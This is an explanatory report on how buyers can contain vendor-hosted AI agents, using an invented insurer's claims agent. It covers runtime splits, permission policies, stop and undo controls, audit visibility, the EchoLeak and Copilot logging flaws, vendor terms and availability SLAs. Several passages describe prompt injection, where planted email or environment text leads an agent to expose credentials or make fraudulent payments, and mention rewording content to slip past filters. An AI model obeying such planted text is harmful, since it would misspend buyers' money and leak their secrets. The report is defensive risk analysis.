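# Securing AI agents run by outside vendors through contracts and service levels

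## Who controls what when a vendor runs the agent

An AI agent is a program in which a language model works on a task by choosing an action, taking in the result and choosing the next one. Unlike a chatbot, which returns text for a person to act on, an agent can send an email, change a record or pay a bill itself. Many organisations now rent agents as an online service from a vendor, the company that runs the software. The buyer is the organisation that uses the agent and answers for its effects. The runtime is the software and machines on which the agent works, and a hosted agent is one whose runtime the vendor operates.

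A company that runs a program on its own servers can restrict it, monitor it, shut it down and repair any damage it causes. For hosted agents, "containment" needs a broad meaning that covers all four tasks. Security engineers usually use the word only for keeping an incident from spreading, and treat detection and recovery as separate work. With a hosted agent, the vendor owns much of the systems needed for all four tasks, so the buyer has only as much control as the vendor has built and agreed to provide.

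The running example is an invented insurer that pays a vendor $30,000 a month for a hosted claims agent. The agent reads incoming email, looks up the insurer's policies and makes up to 120 payments an hour, averaging $200 each.

### One claim, layer by layer

Suppose a policyholder writes that a leaking pipe has ruined a carpet. The insurer's mail system passes the message to the vendor's service, which opens a session (one run of the agent on one task).

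The **model** is the language model itself, which takes in text and produces text but cannot open a database on its own. The **instructions** are standing text the insurer wrote about which claims to pay and when to hand a case to a person. The **orchestration loop**, also called the harness, is an ordinary program that connects the two. It sends the model the instructions, the email and a list of available tools. The model returns either a final answer or a request to use a tool, such as a policy lookup. If the model requests a tool, the loop runs it, adds the result to the conversation and calls the model again, repeating this until the model returns a final answer. Anthropic's *Migration* guide, for developers moving an agent onto the company's hosted service, includes a working loop in fewer than thirty lines of Python.

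**Tools** are the functions that the loop can call. The insurer's agent has three, which let it read mail, query policies and make payments. Other tools run commands or code, usually inside a sandbox, which isolates the code from everything else. **Credentials** are the keys and tokens the agent uses to access the insurer's systems. **Memory** is the information kept beyond a single model call, from the conversation so far to notes for later sessions. **Logs** record what happened, and engineers call them telemetry when a running system emits them about its own activity. The agent's actions take effect in the **buyer's own systems**, which here are the mail server, the policy database and the payment system.

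Where these layers run matters as much as how well they are built. Anthropic's *Scaling Managed Agents* describes an early design that put the loop, the session log and the sandbox in one container, where code written by the model ran alongside the credentials. An attacker who planted instructions in something the agent read (prompt injection) could then get at the credentials just by getting the model to read its own environment. Anthropic's engineers moved the credentials out of the sandbox's reach. Some are now kept in a vault, and a separate proxy fetches them when the agent calls an outside tool. Every customer got this fix without doing anything, but only the vendor could have made it.

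### Three ways to divide the runtime

In the first arrangement, the customer runs nearly everything. Anthropic's *Operate Claude Managed Agents inside your security perimeter* (2026) announced a private beta in November in which the customer operates the server, the database and the machines where tools run, and holds the credentials and session history. The model runs outside the customer's systems, so requests go to Anthropic or to a cloud company that offers its models. In *Self-hosted Managed Agents*, Vonk (2026) points out that these requests include the contents of files the agent reads and the output of its commands. Vonk worked from the documentation and did not run the beta. He also found that, by default, if a safety filter declines a request sent to Anthropic, a different and possibly weaker model may answer it. A customer who knows about this setting can switch it off.

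In the second arrangement, the vendor runs the agent's loop and the buyer's machines run its tools. Anthropic's *Self-hosted sandboxes* describes the sequence. The buyer creates a session, Anthropic places it in a queue, and a worker program on the buyer's side claims it. When the model, running at Anthropic, requests a tool call, the worker carries it out locally and posts the result back. The tools' inputs and outputs therefore still reach the vendor, which also stores the agent's long-term memory. Cloudflare's *Run Claude Managed Agents in a sandbox* offers a template for the buyer's half that gives each session its own sandbox and applies a policy to its outbound traffic.

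The third arrangement is the ordinary hosted agent, where the vendor runs the agent loop and sandbox and stores the history. Anthropic's *Claude Managed Agents overview* describes this as a fully managed environment and lists the other two arrangements as options. Qoder, another cloud agent vendor, documents a similar setup in which its service runs the agent and the buyer's software responds when a tool call needs approval.

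All three arrangements are recent. KIberblick's *Claude Managed Agents jetzt im eigenen Netz* (2026) dates Anthropic's split version to May and the self-hosted one to November. According to VentureBeat's *Claude agents can finally connect to enterprise APIs without leaking credentials*, OpenAI added local execution to its agent toolkit in April in response to similar demand, evidently from buyers who want to control some of the runtime themselves.

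The table follows Anthropic's three versions; other vendors may divide control differently. "Via vendor" means the buyer gives the order and the vendor's software carries it out. "All four" means limit, see, stop and undo.

| Layer | Buyer runs all but the model | Vendor runs the loop, buyer runs the tools | Vendor runs everything |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model | Buyer: see requests and answers, stop sending them. Model provider: limit, undo | Vendor: all four. Buyer picks the model and sees its output | Vendor: all four. Buyer picks the model and sees its output |
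| Instructions | Buyer: all four | Buyer via vendor: all four | Buyer via vendor: all four |
| Orchestration loop | Buyer: all four | Buyer via vendor: limit, see, stop. Vendor: undo | Buyer via vendor: limit, see, stop. Vendor: undo |
| Tools | Buyer: all four | Buyer: all four inside its own sandbox. Vendor's service calls outside tool servers | Buyer via vendor: limit, see, stop. Vendor: undo |
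| Credentials | Buyer: all four | Buyer: all four for keys in its sandbox. Keys in the vendor's vault: as in the next column | Buyer: limit, stop and undo, by issuing, cancelling and replacing keys. Vendor: see their use |
| Memory | Buyer: all four | Buyer via vendor: all four, with a working copy in the buyer's sandbox | Buyer via vendor: all four |
| Logs | Buyer keeps them | Vendor keeps the full history. Buyer can read and delete it, and can keep its own record of tool calls | Vendor keeps the full history. Buyer can read and delete it |
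| Buyer's own systems | Buyer: all four | Buyer: all four | Buyer: all four |

Only the bottom row is the same in every column. The insurer can refuse a payment in its own payment system no matter what the vendor does.

Taking back the other rows requires money and skill. Anthropic's *The evolution of agentic surfaces* (2026) argues for hosting on the grounds that teams lose development time to security, permissions and the storage of state before their agent does any useful work. Anthropic sells hosting, but the burden is real. Vonk notes that a customer who self-hosts takes on the updates, the logging and the deletion policy, and that the server does not delete sessions based on age. Pogorelec (2026), in *Self-hosted Claude Managed Agents keeps agent credentials in your environment*, adds that the customer must also correctly enforce the list of network addresses the agent may contact,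 using its own firewall. A small insurer might well do these jobs worse than its vendor.

### Limit, see, stop, undo

Under Anthropic's *Permission policies*, the buyer decides in advance whether calls to each tool run automatically, wait for the buyer's approval, or go to Anthropic's server for a decision. Built-in tools run automatically unless the buyer changes the setting, while tools from outside servers wait for approval. The buyer writes the policy and the vendor's software enforces it. A stricter policy applies only to sessions that start after the change. If the server refuses a call as high-risk, the buyer cannot overrule it. The server also treats whatever the buyer posts as a user message as evidence of what the buyer wants. If an insurer forwards claimants' emails as user messages, the server may therefore treat the claimants' requests as the insurer's own. Anthropic advises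 requiring approval for any tool that such people should not be able to trigger without review.

Custom tools avoid this dependence. When the agent calls one, the vendor's service sends a request to the buyer's own application, which can execute or reject it. If the insurer builds its payment function as a custom tool, its own code handles every payment even though the vendor runs the rest of the agent.

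The buyer sees what the agent is doing through a feed that the vendor supplies. Anthropic's *Session event stream* describes live updates and a complete event history, including tool calls and their results, but the vendor's system writes these records. The buyer can check them against traces in its own systems, such as its mail server and payment system. It has no independent way to notice gaps in the record of activity that stays inside the vendor's cloud.

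On Anthropic's service, the buyer stops an agent by sending an interrupt, which joins a queue. A model response in progress ends immediately, but the interrupt can take longer to apply while tool calls are running, and it does not end any separate "workflow runs" that the agent has open. Once it applies, the session reports the same reason for stopping as a turn that finished normally. If an agent can make two payments a minute, the buyer needs to know how long the delay can last, and that figure has to come from the vendor. As a fallback, the insurer can cancel the agent's payment credential from its own side of the boundary.

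The vendor can help least with undoing what an agent has done. It can restore an earlier version of the instructions or recover the state of a sandbox, but recovering money that has left the insurer's account is up to the insurer, its bank and the recipient. The vendor's design can still make the damage larger or smaller. Suppose a payment request times out and nobody knows whether the money was sent. *A Contract-Centered Architecture for Scalable and Manageable Agentic Runtimes* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) ties safe recovery from such a failure to a receipt for the effect and rules for recognising duplicates. Without them, if the vendor's loop passes the error back to the model, the model may request the payment again. The insurer would need to know how the loop handles retries, or make its own payment system reject duplicates.

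### Shared responsibility, and why agents strain it

Cloud providers and their customers already divide security work under the shared-responsibility model. The provider secures the parts it runs, and the customer is responsible for what it puts there and how it configures the service. The customer's share depends on the service. Customers who rent bare virtual machines must patch the operating system, while those who rent a finished application mostly manage user accounts and data.

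Anthropic's *Security model* applies the convention to the split arrangement. Anthropic is responsible for the integrity of sessions and the work queue, and for keeping customers apart from one another. The buyer is responsible for its sandbox, its outbound network rules, its keys and the permissions its tools run with. Anthropic says it cannot know that a buyer's key has leaked or detect a compromised component in the buyer's sandbox. These limits are reasonable, since a vendor that sees only part of a system cannot sensibly guarantee all of it. The Australian Signals Directorate's *Artificial intelligence and machine learning* (2025) guidance recommends settling the division early, outlining shared responsibilities with AI vendors and writing security requirements into the contract.

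The convention assumes that each part does what its owner set it to do, so a failure can be traced to a part and then to its owner. That assumption doesn't hold for an agent, because nobody specifies the particular actions it takes. Suppose a fraudulent email leads the insurer's agent to pay a claim it should have refused. The vendor supplied the model, the insurer wrote the loose instructions, and an outsider wrote the deceptive text. The payment tool carried out exactly the call the loop passed to it. Every component may have worked as documented, so the loss may not be traceable to any one owner.

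Mayer Brown's *Key Contract Issues in Agentic AI Implementation and Integration Deals* (2026) proposes that responsibility should follow control, so whoever has the right and the practical ability to make a decision should generally bear more of its risk. It concedes that this will often be hard to apply, because an agent's behaviour also depends on the quality of the buyer's data, unwritten business rules and model changes made by third parties. The guide covers companies that build agents inside a client's environment, and it notes that different terms would apply to a company that also hosts the tools. The principle still applies when the vendor runs the agent. If only the vendor can stop the agent, it has a weak case for refusing to promise how quickly it will do so. The buyer likewise has a weak case for making the vendor cover all losses from payments that the buyer let the agent make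 without review.

### The words of the contract

Contracts for hosted services usually include a service level agreement (SLA), which sets measurable targets and the remedy for missing them. The usual target is availability, the share of time the service works, and the usual remedy is a service credit, which reduces the buyer's bill. A containment service level sets a target and a remedy for a safety function. For example, the insurer might ask the vendor to suspend the agent within five minutes of a request. An availability target would not cover this, because an agent that is paying the wrong people still counts as available.

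Targets for the agent's own conduct are harder to write. Mayer Brown separates operational commitments, such as uptime and incident response, from agent-performance commitments, such as the share of tasks completed or handed to a person. Because the same input can produce different outputs, one successful demonstration proves little, so the firm suggests acceptance tests that measure results statistically over an agreed set of cases. The time it takes to suspend the agent is an operational commitment, and a buyer can measure it directly.

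Other terms cover what the buyer cannot observe or did not choose. An audit right lets the buyer inspect the vendor's records, systems or premises, directly or through a third party. A change notice is advance warning that a model, tool, safeguard or supplier behind the service will change. Vendors depend on their own suppliers, so a buyer may also want a flow-down, which requires the vendor to impose the same terms on those suppliers. Without one, the insurer's five-minute deadline could depend on a cloud company that never agreed to any deadline.

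Two further terms determine who pays when one side breaks a promise. An indemnity is a promise to cover specified losses or claims, such as a lawsuit by a third party. A liability cap limits how much one side can owe the other, often based on the fees under the contract. Mayer Brown warns that such caps are difficult to set for agents because the fees may be small compared with the harm that fast-acting software can do, and neither side can yet model that risk well. For the insurer, a fee-based cap would start from the $30,000 it pays each month, which is unrelated to how much money the agent can send out.

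## What the buyer can and cannot see

The insurer can enforce terms like these only if it can establish what the agent did. Suppose that three months after the agent pays for the carpet, an auditor discovers that the policy had lapsed before the pipe leaked. The agent may have misread the policy record, obeyed text that someone planted in the email, or followed instructions that the insurer wrote too loosely. Each cause needs a different fix, and a different party may have to pay. To find out which it was, the auditor needs the traces the agent left, but the insurer holds only some of them.

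### The traces of one claim

| Trace | What it could show the auditor | Who holds it | What the insurer can get |
|---|---|---|---|
| Insurer's application logs | Which email arrived, which policy the agent looked up, what it paid and when | Insurer | All of it |
| Vendor's customer dashboard | Which sessions ran, which tools they called and what failed | Vendor | Whatever the vendor displays, for as long as the vendor keeps it |
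| Model-call records | The text that entered the model at each step, what came out, and which model answered | Vendor, or the company that supplies its model | Anything from a full history to nothing, depending on the vendor |
| Internal prompts | Instructions that the vendor adds to the insurer's own | Vendor | Only what the vendor discloses |
| Safety-filter decisions | Whether a filter checked the email or the payment, and how it rated them | Vendor or model supplier | The outcome, such as a refused call, but not necessarily the reason |
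| Patterns across customers | Whether similar emails misled the agent at other insurers | Vendor | Nothing, unless the vendor issues a warning |

The insurer can prove from its own logs that the agent looked up the policy and that the database returned a lapsed status, but not why the agent paid anyway. To find that out, the auditor needs the model-call records. She could learn more from them than from most investigations of a human clerk, who leaves no transcript of everything he read before approving a payment. *Governing AI Agents* (2025) points out that developers can design agents to record their activities automatically and in detail, though it still describes current agents as black boxes. The agent may well leave a transcript, but it would be on the vendor's machines.

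An investigator who doesn't know about the vendor's internal prompts can misread the agent's behavior. If the vendor's prompt tells the agent to finish tasks without interrupting people, and the insurer's instructions tell it to refer doubtful claims to a person, the agent may appear to ignore the insurer's instructions. The auditor would then rewrite those instructions even though they didn't cause the problem.

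The vendor's filter decisions affect who is to blame. If the filter rated the email as suspicious but let it through, the vendor had a warning that the insurer never received. Only the vendor can see patterns across its customers. An odd email that looks like chance to one insurer is part of a campaign if forty insurers received the same wording.

### The buyer in the position of a tool provider

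The idea of treating all this as a problem of "visibility" comes from *Visibility into AI Agents* (Chan, Ezell and colleagues, 2024), which defines the term as information about where, why, how and by whom agents are used. The paper distinguishes the deployer, which operates the agent and can generally see all its outputs, from the tool provider, which sees only the agent's dealings with its own service. An airline whose website sells a ticket to an agent is a tool provider in this sense.

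In *Signals in the Noise*, Bollinger, Aboserie and colleagues (2026) take up that distinction outside procurement. They ask whether outside investigators could use public information and the methods of cyber threat intelligence to detect an AI system operating beyond human control. They reviewed the literature and held 14 interviews with practitioners in fields such as AI security, frontier model deployment and digital investigation. The interviews were held under the Chatham House Rule, which lets researchers use what they hear but not name the speaker.

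To work out which traces exist and who can read them, they divide agents into four deployment configurations:

- **Cloud-hosted enterprise agents.** An organisation runs the agent on its own servers or in its own cloud account and calls a model through a commercial interface. The model provider logs each call, and the organisation's monitoring tools record what the agent does with its own tools.
- **Agents embedded in hosted software.** A vendor delivers the agent as part of a commercial product, possibly to hundreds of clients at once.
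- **Hybrid agents.** Everything except the model runs on the organisation's own hardware. The organisation can record file access at the level of the operating system, where the agent cannot easily tamper with the record.
- **Fully local agents.** The operator downloads a model and runs everything itself, so no outside company sees anything.

An organisation that runs its own agent is the deployer. Bollinger and colleagues find that the roles reverse when the agent comes embedded in hosted software. The vendor is then the deployer and holds the consolidated record, while the client is in the position of a tool provider. The client sees a filtered view of its own activity through the vendor's reports, but cannot see the vendor's records of the model's work or any pattern across other clients. The insurer fits this description well, because the vendor's loop calls its payment system like any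 other service. The insurer is therefore responsible for everything the agent does but sees only about as much of it as the airline would.

The vendor chooses how much to filter what the buyer sees. Anthropic's event history, for example, gives a buyer much more than an airline gets.

The finding rests on published work and on reasoning about which party runs which part of the system. Bollinger and colleagues credit the comparison with a tool provider to Chan and colleagues, and their chapter on traces draws on only four of the 14 interviews. Those four contributed a point about concentration. A vendor's agent may have deep and legitimate access to the data of hundreds of organisations, so a fault in it can affect all of them. No single client can see this happening, and the vendor is not obliged to disclose it.

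The method has other limits. A small team did the project in twelve weeks and presents the four configurations as a first attempt. The interviewees are anonymous, so readers cannot judge what interests they might have. Much of the literature comes from engineers describing which traces a system can produce. It does not establish which traces companies keep or for how long, which matters to the auditor looking for a three-month-old record. The team also did not measure how much any vendor shares with its customers, so the work is weak evidence of what a particular buyer would receive on request, though it is good evidence of where records accumulate.

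Two of the interviews contain advice that a buyer could use. A security engineer said that, after years of trying to flag abnormal behaviour automatically, "we never really succeeded at that". Another interviewee recommended focusing on what agents produce and whether it is bad. The insurer can do this without the vendor's help, because the payments end up in its own accounts. It could have a person recheck a random sample of paid claims every week. Interviewees also warned that people review an agent's work less critically as the agent proves useful, which is a reason to fix the sample size in advance.

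### What vendors publish before the sale

A buyer will see little once the agent is running and may hope to learn more before signing. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng et al., 2026) examined what the public could find out about 30 prominent agents as of 31 December 2025. Thirteen were enterprise platforms, twelve were chat assistants and five worked mainly through a browser. The index covers 45 fields of information for each agent, and a second person reviewed every entry. Developers had four weeks to send corrections, but only four developers sent substantive comments.

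Eight of the 45 fields for each agent concerned safety, for a total of 240 across the 30 agents, and the researchers found no public information for 135 of them. Enterprise agents, the kind the insurer might buy, had the largest share of gaps, at 69 of 104 fields, compared with 42 of 96 for chat assistants. Developers disclosed no internal safety test results for 25 of the 30 agents, and the researchers found nothing about third-party testing for 23.

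Only four agents had their own system card, a document that reports safety tests of the agent itself and not just the model inside it. These were ChatGPT Agent, OpenAI Codex, Claude Code and Gemini 2.5 Computer Use. Staufer and colleagues argue that dangerous behaviour can come from an agent's planning, tools and memory as well as from its model. A test of how a model answers harmful questions therefore gives the insurer little idea of how an agent built on it will handle a payment tool. According to the AI Agent Index website, 13 of the agents worked at the highest levels of autonomy, and only four of those had any published safety evaluation of the agent.

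In the same study, ten agents gave customers detailed traces of their actions and six showed a summary of their reasoning. Twelve offered no monitoring of usage, or only a notice when the customer reached a limit. For many of the enterprise agents, the public documents did not make clear whether a customer could monitor individual runs.

Enterprise vendors publish more about compliance. Many hold certificates such as SOC 2 or ISO 27001, which cover how a company manages information security. These certificates are worth having, but they don't show whether an agent pays the wrong claims. Staufer and colleagues describe Breeze, a set of agents from the business-software company HubSpot. HubSpot lists its certifications and mentions a penetration test, in which hired specialists try to break in, but gives neither the method nor the results.

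They also use Breeze to show that the vendor lacks information too. HubSpot cannot anticipate every way a customer will use an agent, and the customer cannot inspect the model. Similarly, the insurer's vendor can read every step of the carpet claim and still not know that the insurer would consider the payment a mistake.

These counts measure what a buyer can learn without asking. An empty field means the researchers found nothing public, but the vendor may have test reports that it shows to serious customers in confidence. The sample also leaves out agents built for one industry, which would exclude the insurer's claims agent, and some vendors will have published more since. Bollinger and colleagues mention other sources buyers can use, such as commercial services that rate a vendor's security from the outside and software bills of materials, which list a product's components.

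### A flaw repaired on the vendor's servers

Microsoft 365 Copilot is an assistant built into Word, Outlook and Microsoft's other office programs, and it can read a customer's email and files. In January 2025, researchers at the startup Aim Security found a flaw, which they named EchoLeak, that could expose this data to an outsider without the user clicking on anything. They reported it to Microsoft. *New Microsoft Copilot flaw signals broader risk of AI agents being hacked* (Goldman, 2025) reports that Microsoft tried a fix in April, found related problems in May, and had finished the repair by the time Aim made the flaw public on 11 June. Aim's co-founder Adir Gruss told Goldman that five months was very long for a flaw of this sort, and that the delay was partly due to the flaw's novelty.

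Only Microsoft could repair the flaw. Customers could have switched Copilot off or reduced its access during those months, but they had no public warning that gave them a reason to. SecurityWeek reported that Microsoft made the repair on its own servers and customers didn't have to do anything. This was an advantage, because if customers had needed to install an update themselves, some would have put it off and stayed exposed.

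Customers could learn very little about whether anyone had used the flaw against them. Microsoft told Goldman that the flaw had affected no customers. The public entry, reproduced in GCVE's *CVE-2025-32711* (2025), describes the flaw in one sentence, gives Microsoft's severity score of 9.3 out of 10, and tags the flaw as existing only in a hosted service. It also includes an assessment by CISA, the US government's cybersecurity agency, of "Exploitation: none", which means only that the agency knew of no attacks. The entry does not give the period of exposure, list signs of an attack that customers could search for, or explain how anyone had checked for attacks.

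Gruss also told Goldman that a user would have been unable to trace what had happened. A customer who wanted to verify Microsoft's statement could read Aim's research and search any records it had kept, but Microsoft held the fullest evidence, so the customer could not confirm the statement independently. Nothing suggests that the statement was wrong, and Microsoft was better placed to know than any customer because it could examine its whole service at once.

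Even this brief public entry for EchoLeak would probably not exist under Microsoft's older policy. Microsoft's *Anatomy of a cloud service security update* (2022) explains that the company then gave cloud flaws a public number only when customers or others in the industry had to act. Its *Toward greater transparency* (2024) promises to publish critical cloud flaws whether or not customers have to do anything.

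Microsoft also notifies affected customers privately, according to Neowin's *Microsoft explains how it handles security updates for cloud services*, so a customer that hears nothing has to assume it was not affected. A year after EchoLeak, Microsoft's *M365 Copilot Information Disclosure Vulnerability* (2026) described another flaw in the same way. Microsoft had already dealt with the problem, customers had nothing to do, and the exploitation field read "No" without supporting evidence.

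A customer's own audit log may not fill the gap, because the vendor's software writes that log too. In August 2025 Zack Korman, chief technology officer of Pistachio, disclosed that Copilot could give a user information from a file without recording the access in the customer's log. Neowin's *Microsoft Copilot's quiet flaw exposes audit log failures* reports that Microsoft fixed the fault and that Korman went public after Microsoft said it would not tell customers. OECD's *Microsoft Copilot Flaw Enables Undetectable Access to Sensitive Files* (2025) classifies the episode as an AI incident. A customer who checked its log before the fix and found nothing unusual had no reason to suspect missing entries.

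*Uncovering agent logging gaps in Copilot Studio* (2026), by the security company Datadog, reports a similar problem. Datadog created an agent in Microsoft's agent-building tool, changed its login and logging settings, shared it and published it. After 24 hours, the log had no entry for four kinds of change that Microsoft's documentation listed as logged. Microsoft fixed all four by early October 2025, but in November Datadog found two of them missing again. In March 2026 the logging was still unreliable, and Microsoft's engineers said they could not reproduce the fault. Datadog sells monitoring products and so has an interest in the result, but any buyer can repeat the test by making a known change and looking for it in the log.

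### Agents inside software the buyer already has

The insurer knows that it bought a claims agent, but it may not know about an agent that arrives inside other software. Suppose the supplier of its customer-records software adds an agent in a routine update. The insurer signed that contract years ago, so nobody runs a tender or a security review. The software already has access to the customer records, so the agent may need no new key, in which case the insurer's security staff receive no request to approve or refuse. Bollinger and colleagues note that the client of an embedded agent did not build it and can set its access only within the options the vendor offers.

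Staufer and colleagues found that enterprise agents often start automatically after an event, such as a new email or a change in a database. In HubSpot's Breeze, actions need a person's approval by default, but agents that start this way can work in the background without it. One employee could set up such an agent in an afternoon, and it might then act on every record that changes.

A buyer can look for these agents if the software records when they are added. Microsoft (2025) announced that, from late October, customers' audit logs would by default record when Copilot agents are deployed or updated and when their settings change. An administrator can use these logs to find agents that no colleague has mentioned. If a supplier offers nothing similar, the insurer would have to ask about new agents at every update, or watch its own systems for activity that no employee can explain.

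### Public and private buyers

A city might use a similar agent to settle claims from residents whose cars were damaged by potholes. If the agent refuses a claim, the resident may ask for the records behind the decision. Chan and colleagues list official records and freedom-of-information requests among the ways citizens monitor their governments. The city can hand over only what it holds or can obtain, and the most informative record is in the vendor's cloud. Laws differ on whether that record counts as the city's own. In practice, the first difficulty is that the record may no longer exist when the resident asks for it.

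The city also owes people reasons for its decisions, which the insurer may not. A resident has only one city to claim from, whereas an unhappy policyholder can switch insurers. If the vendor treats its prompts and filter ratings as confidential, the city may have to defend a decision it cannot fully explain. The city may also have very few staff to work on the problem, and a procurement officer who buys road salt as well as software is unlikely to test a log as Datadog did, or to notice before signing that a clause about records is missing.

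The vendor may see too much of a private buyer's information. An insurer's instructions to the agent could include the amount below which it pays claims without investigating, which would be useful to fraudsters and competitors. The same secrets appear in the logs that would help an auditor. Bollinger and colleagues report that some model providers let enterprise customers turn off the logging of inputs and outputs, and delete stored records on request. An insurer that uses these options to protect its secrets loses the evidence it would need after a bad payment. If the vendor allows exports, the insurer can avoid this tradeoff by copying the logs to its own systems before deleting them from the vendor's.

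### Why vendors withhold data

The most obvious reason to keep patterns across customers private is that the insurer would not want details of its claims to appear in a warning to a rival, and the vendor owes its other customers the same discretion. Privacy can also limit what a vendor puts in a single customer's log. Splunk's *Getting Started With Copilot Log Analysis for Security in Microsoft 365* argues that sensitive content in a general audit log would violate employees' privacy, because administrators could read it. Splunk, which sells tools for analysing logs, adds that an attacker who took over an administrator's account could steal company secrets from the log.

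Vendors have security reasons not to disclose how their filters work or which flaws remain unrepaired. An attacker who knows the score at which a filter blocks an email can reword the email until it passes. Aim itself kept its EchoLeak research private until Microsoft had finished the repair. Vendors also have intellectual property to protect. Nearly all the agents that Staufer and colleagues studied rely on the GPT, Claude or Gemini model families, so a vendor that rents one of these models may have little to distinguish its product except its prompts and surrounding software.

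These reasons are good, but they justify less secrecy than a vendor might claim. A vendor can keep a filter's threshold secret and still tell the insurer that the filter checked the carpet claim and let it through. It can warn other customers that a certain kind of email has misled the agent without naming the insurer that received it. It can let an independent reviewer compare its internal prompt with the insurer's instructions and report only whether they conflict. If a vendor refuses requests this narrow, it more likely wants to avoid the cost of answering them and is reluctant to give a customer evidence for a claim against it.

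## What vendors' standard terms promise, and what they pay when they fail

Even if the auditor gets every record she wants and they show that the vendor's software caused the mistaken carpet payment, the insurer can recover the money only if the contract makes the vendor liable for that kind of mistake. Many buyers accept the vendor's standard terms by clicking a button, and buyers large enough to negotiate usually start from them.

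The published terms of OpenAI, Anthropic and AWS, Amazon's cloud-computing division, show roughly what a buyer gets by default. They matter even to a buyer that has no contract with these companies, because a smaller vendor that rents its model from one of them has to accept such terms, which limits what it can safely promise its own customers.

### Who answers for what the agent does

OpenAI's *Service terms* (2026), updated on 13 November, include a section on agents that makes customers responsible for whatever an agent does on their behalf. Customers decide what access, authority and instructions the agent gets, and they must set appropriate limits, review its actions and monitor their own accounts. If the agent makes a mistaken payment, customers should raise it with their bank or payment provider.

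AWS has a similar rule for AgentCore Payments, a feature that carries messages between a customer's agents, outside wallet providers and sellers. AWS never holds the money, and its terms make the customer "solely responsible" for any transactions, disputes or payment liability. AWS added this clause in May, according to ConductAtlas (2026), which tracks changes in companies' terms. In September AWS removed the word "Preview" from the feature's description, and ConductAtlas detected no other substantive change.

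Anthropic's *Commercial Terms of Service* is more general, making the customer responsible for all activity under its account and for deciding when a person should review the model's output. AWS's main customer agreement (2026) makes the customer responsible even for activity it did not authorise, unless AWS caused that activity by breaching the agreement. One Microsoft customer agreement is narrower, holding the customer responsible for any use of the products that breaks the agreement.

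Much of this is fair, because the insurer wrote the agent's instructions and chose to let it pay claims without review. But OpenAI's clause makes no exception for an agent that ignores clear instructions or keeps working after the customer tells it to stop. The customer has to review the agent's actions even though the vendor decides how much of them the customer can see.

### The main terms side by side

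Anthropic's terms, which were still current in autumn 2026, are dated 17 June 2025, according to ConductAtlas' *Unilateral Suspension Right*. The OpenAI column uses the company's May 2025 services agreement, but ConductAtlas reports that a newer version took effect on 1 January 2026. ConductAtlas quotes the same exceptions to the liability cap from the newer version, but a buyer should check the other terms against the current text.

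| Term | OpenAI | Anthropic | AWS |
|---|---|---|---|
| Date of main text | May 2025 | June 2025 | June 2026 |
| Availability target | None in the general agreement | None in the general terms | 99.9% a month for Bedrock, its model service |
| Security | Compliance with a defined set of measures; an audit report once a year on request | Reasonable care with confidential information; a separate addendum covers personal data | "Reasonable and appropriate" measures to help customers secure their content |
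| Grounds for suspending a customer | Law, breach of terms, security emergency | Attack or risk to the service, breach, law, materially higher costs, loss of a supplier | Security risk, possible fraud or liability, breach, non-payment, insolvency |
| Warranty on the service | It will match its documentation in all material respects | None: "as is" and "as available" | None: "as is" |
| Indemnity for the customer | Third-party intellectual property claims | Third-party intellectual property claims | Third-party intellectual property claims |
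| Liability cap | Fees paid in the previous 12 months | Fees paid in the previous 12 months | Fees paid in the previous 12 months for the service at fault |

The security commitments protect the customer's data, and a vendor can honour all of them while its agent pays the wrong claims. The warranty in OpenAI's 2025 agreement is more useful to someone buying an agent. If the documentation says that pausing an agent blocks its tool calls, and the calls continue, the buyer can claim a breach of warranty. It is therefore sensible to save a dated copy of the documentation on signing. The warranty would not help if the agent misjudged the carpet claim, because the same agreement disclaims any guarantee that content will be accurate.

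The suspension terms let the vendor stop the service to protect itself, but none of these general terms requires it to stop an agent quickly at the buyer's request. Anthropic accepts no liability for losses from a suspension, while AWS can suspend a customer immediately on notice and gives no service credits for that period. OpenAI's 2025 agreement is milder and promises reasonable efforts to keep a suspension narrow and restore access promptly. ConductAtlas counts clauses like Anthropic's at 250 of the 343 platforms it tracks, but its list mixes business software with consumer services, so the count shows only that such rights are common. The insurer needs people who can settle claims by hand if the vendor suspends its service.

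A buyer that negotiates better terms can still lose them through another document. OpenAI, Anthropic and AWS all provide that their terms for particular services override the main agreement if the two conflict. Anthropic's *Service Specific Terms*, for example, let the company keep and review customer data for safety when the customer uses models it designates as "Covered Models", even if Anthropic had agreed to keep none. A buyer that relies on a negotiated promise should ask for a clause saying that the promise prevails.

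Vendors also change their standard terms often. Anthropic can update its terms with 30 days' notice. AWS can change its main agreement by posting a new version, though it gives 90 days' notice before making a service level agreement worse. *Microsoft Product Terms Update* (2026), by the licensing consultancy SAMexpert, describes the June edition as the third consecutive monthly rewrite of Microsoft's terms for AI services, with several unannounced changes. SAMexpert's *Microsoft Product Terms Update August 2026* (2026) reports that in August Microsoft withdrew its warranty on paid consulting work done without a separate services agreement. That change is relevant to any buyer that had hired Microsoft's consultants to set up an agent on those terms.

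### What an availability target measures

AWS's *Amazon Bedrock Service Level Agreement* (2023) promises commercially reasonable efforts to keep the service available 99.9% of the time each month, which allows 43.2 minutes of downtime in a 30-day month. If availability falls below 99.9%, the customer can claim a credit of 10% of that month's charges. The credit rises to 25% below 99% and to 100% below 95%. AWS's *Amazon Connect Decisions Service Level Agreement* uses the same three bands for a newer product.

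Suppose the insurer's vendor copies this formula for the claims agent. One Saturday a fault leads the agent to approve every claim it reads, and it makes 120 payments an hour for seven hours, for a total of 840 payments, or $168,000. The service answers every request, so it is 100% available under the formula and the insurer gets no credit.

The following month the service goes down completely for seven hours. The agent pays nobody, and the insurer's staff catch up on Monday. The service was available for 713 of the month's 720 hours, or 99.03%, so the insurer gets a credit of $3,000, which is 10% of its $30,000 fee. This outage cost the insurer little, but it got no credit for the earlier failure, which cost it $168,000. Even a full refund of the month's fee, which would take more than 36 hours of downtime, would cover only 75 minutes of wrong payments.

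Availability targets can also discourage a vendor from acting safely. If the vendor notices the odd payments on Saturday and pauses the agent to investigate, the pause may count as downtime, and the vendor may owe a credit. AWS avoids this by not counting periods when it has suspended a customer under its agreement. The insurer's contract could likewise exclude from downtime any pause that the insurer requests or that the vendor makes for a documented safety reason.

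The rules for counting downtime matter as much as the percentage. AWS divides the month into five-minute intervals and measures the share of requests in each that fail with error code 500 (a server fault). Slow or wrong answers do not count as errors. If the customer sends no requests during an interval, AWS treats it as fully available. The insurer could therefore lose its credit by sensibly pausing its requests during an outage. If the service is down for seven hours but the insurer's software stops sending requests after half an hour, only six of the month's 8,640 intervals show errors, and availability is 99.93%, which is above the target. A buyer could avoid this by having its software send one small test request every five minutes.

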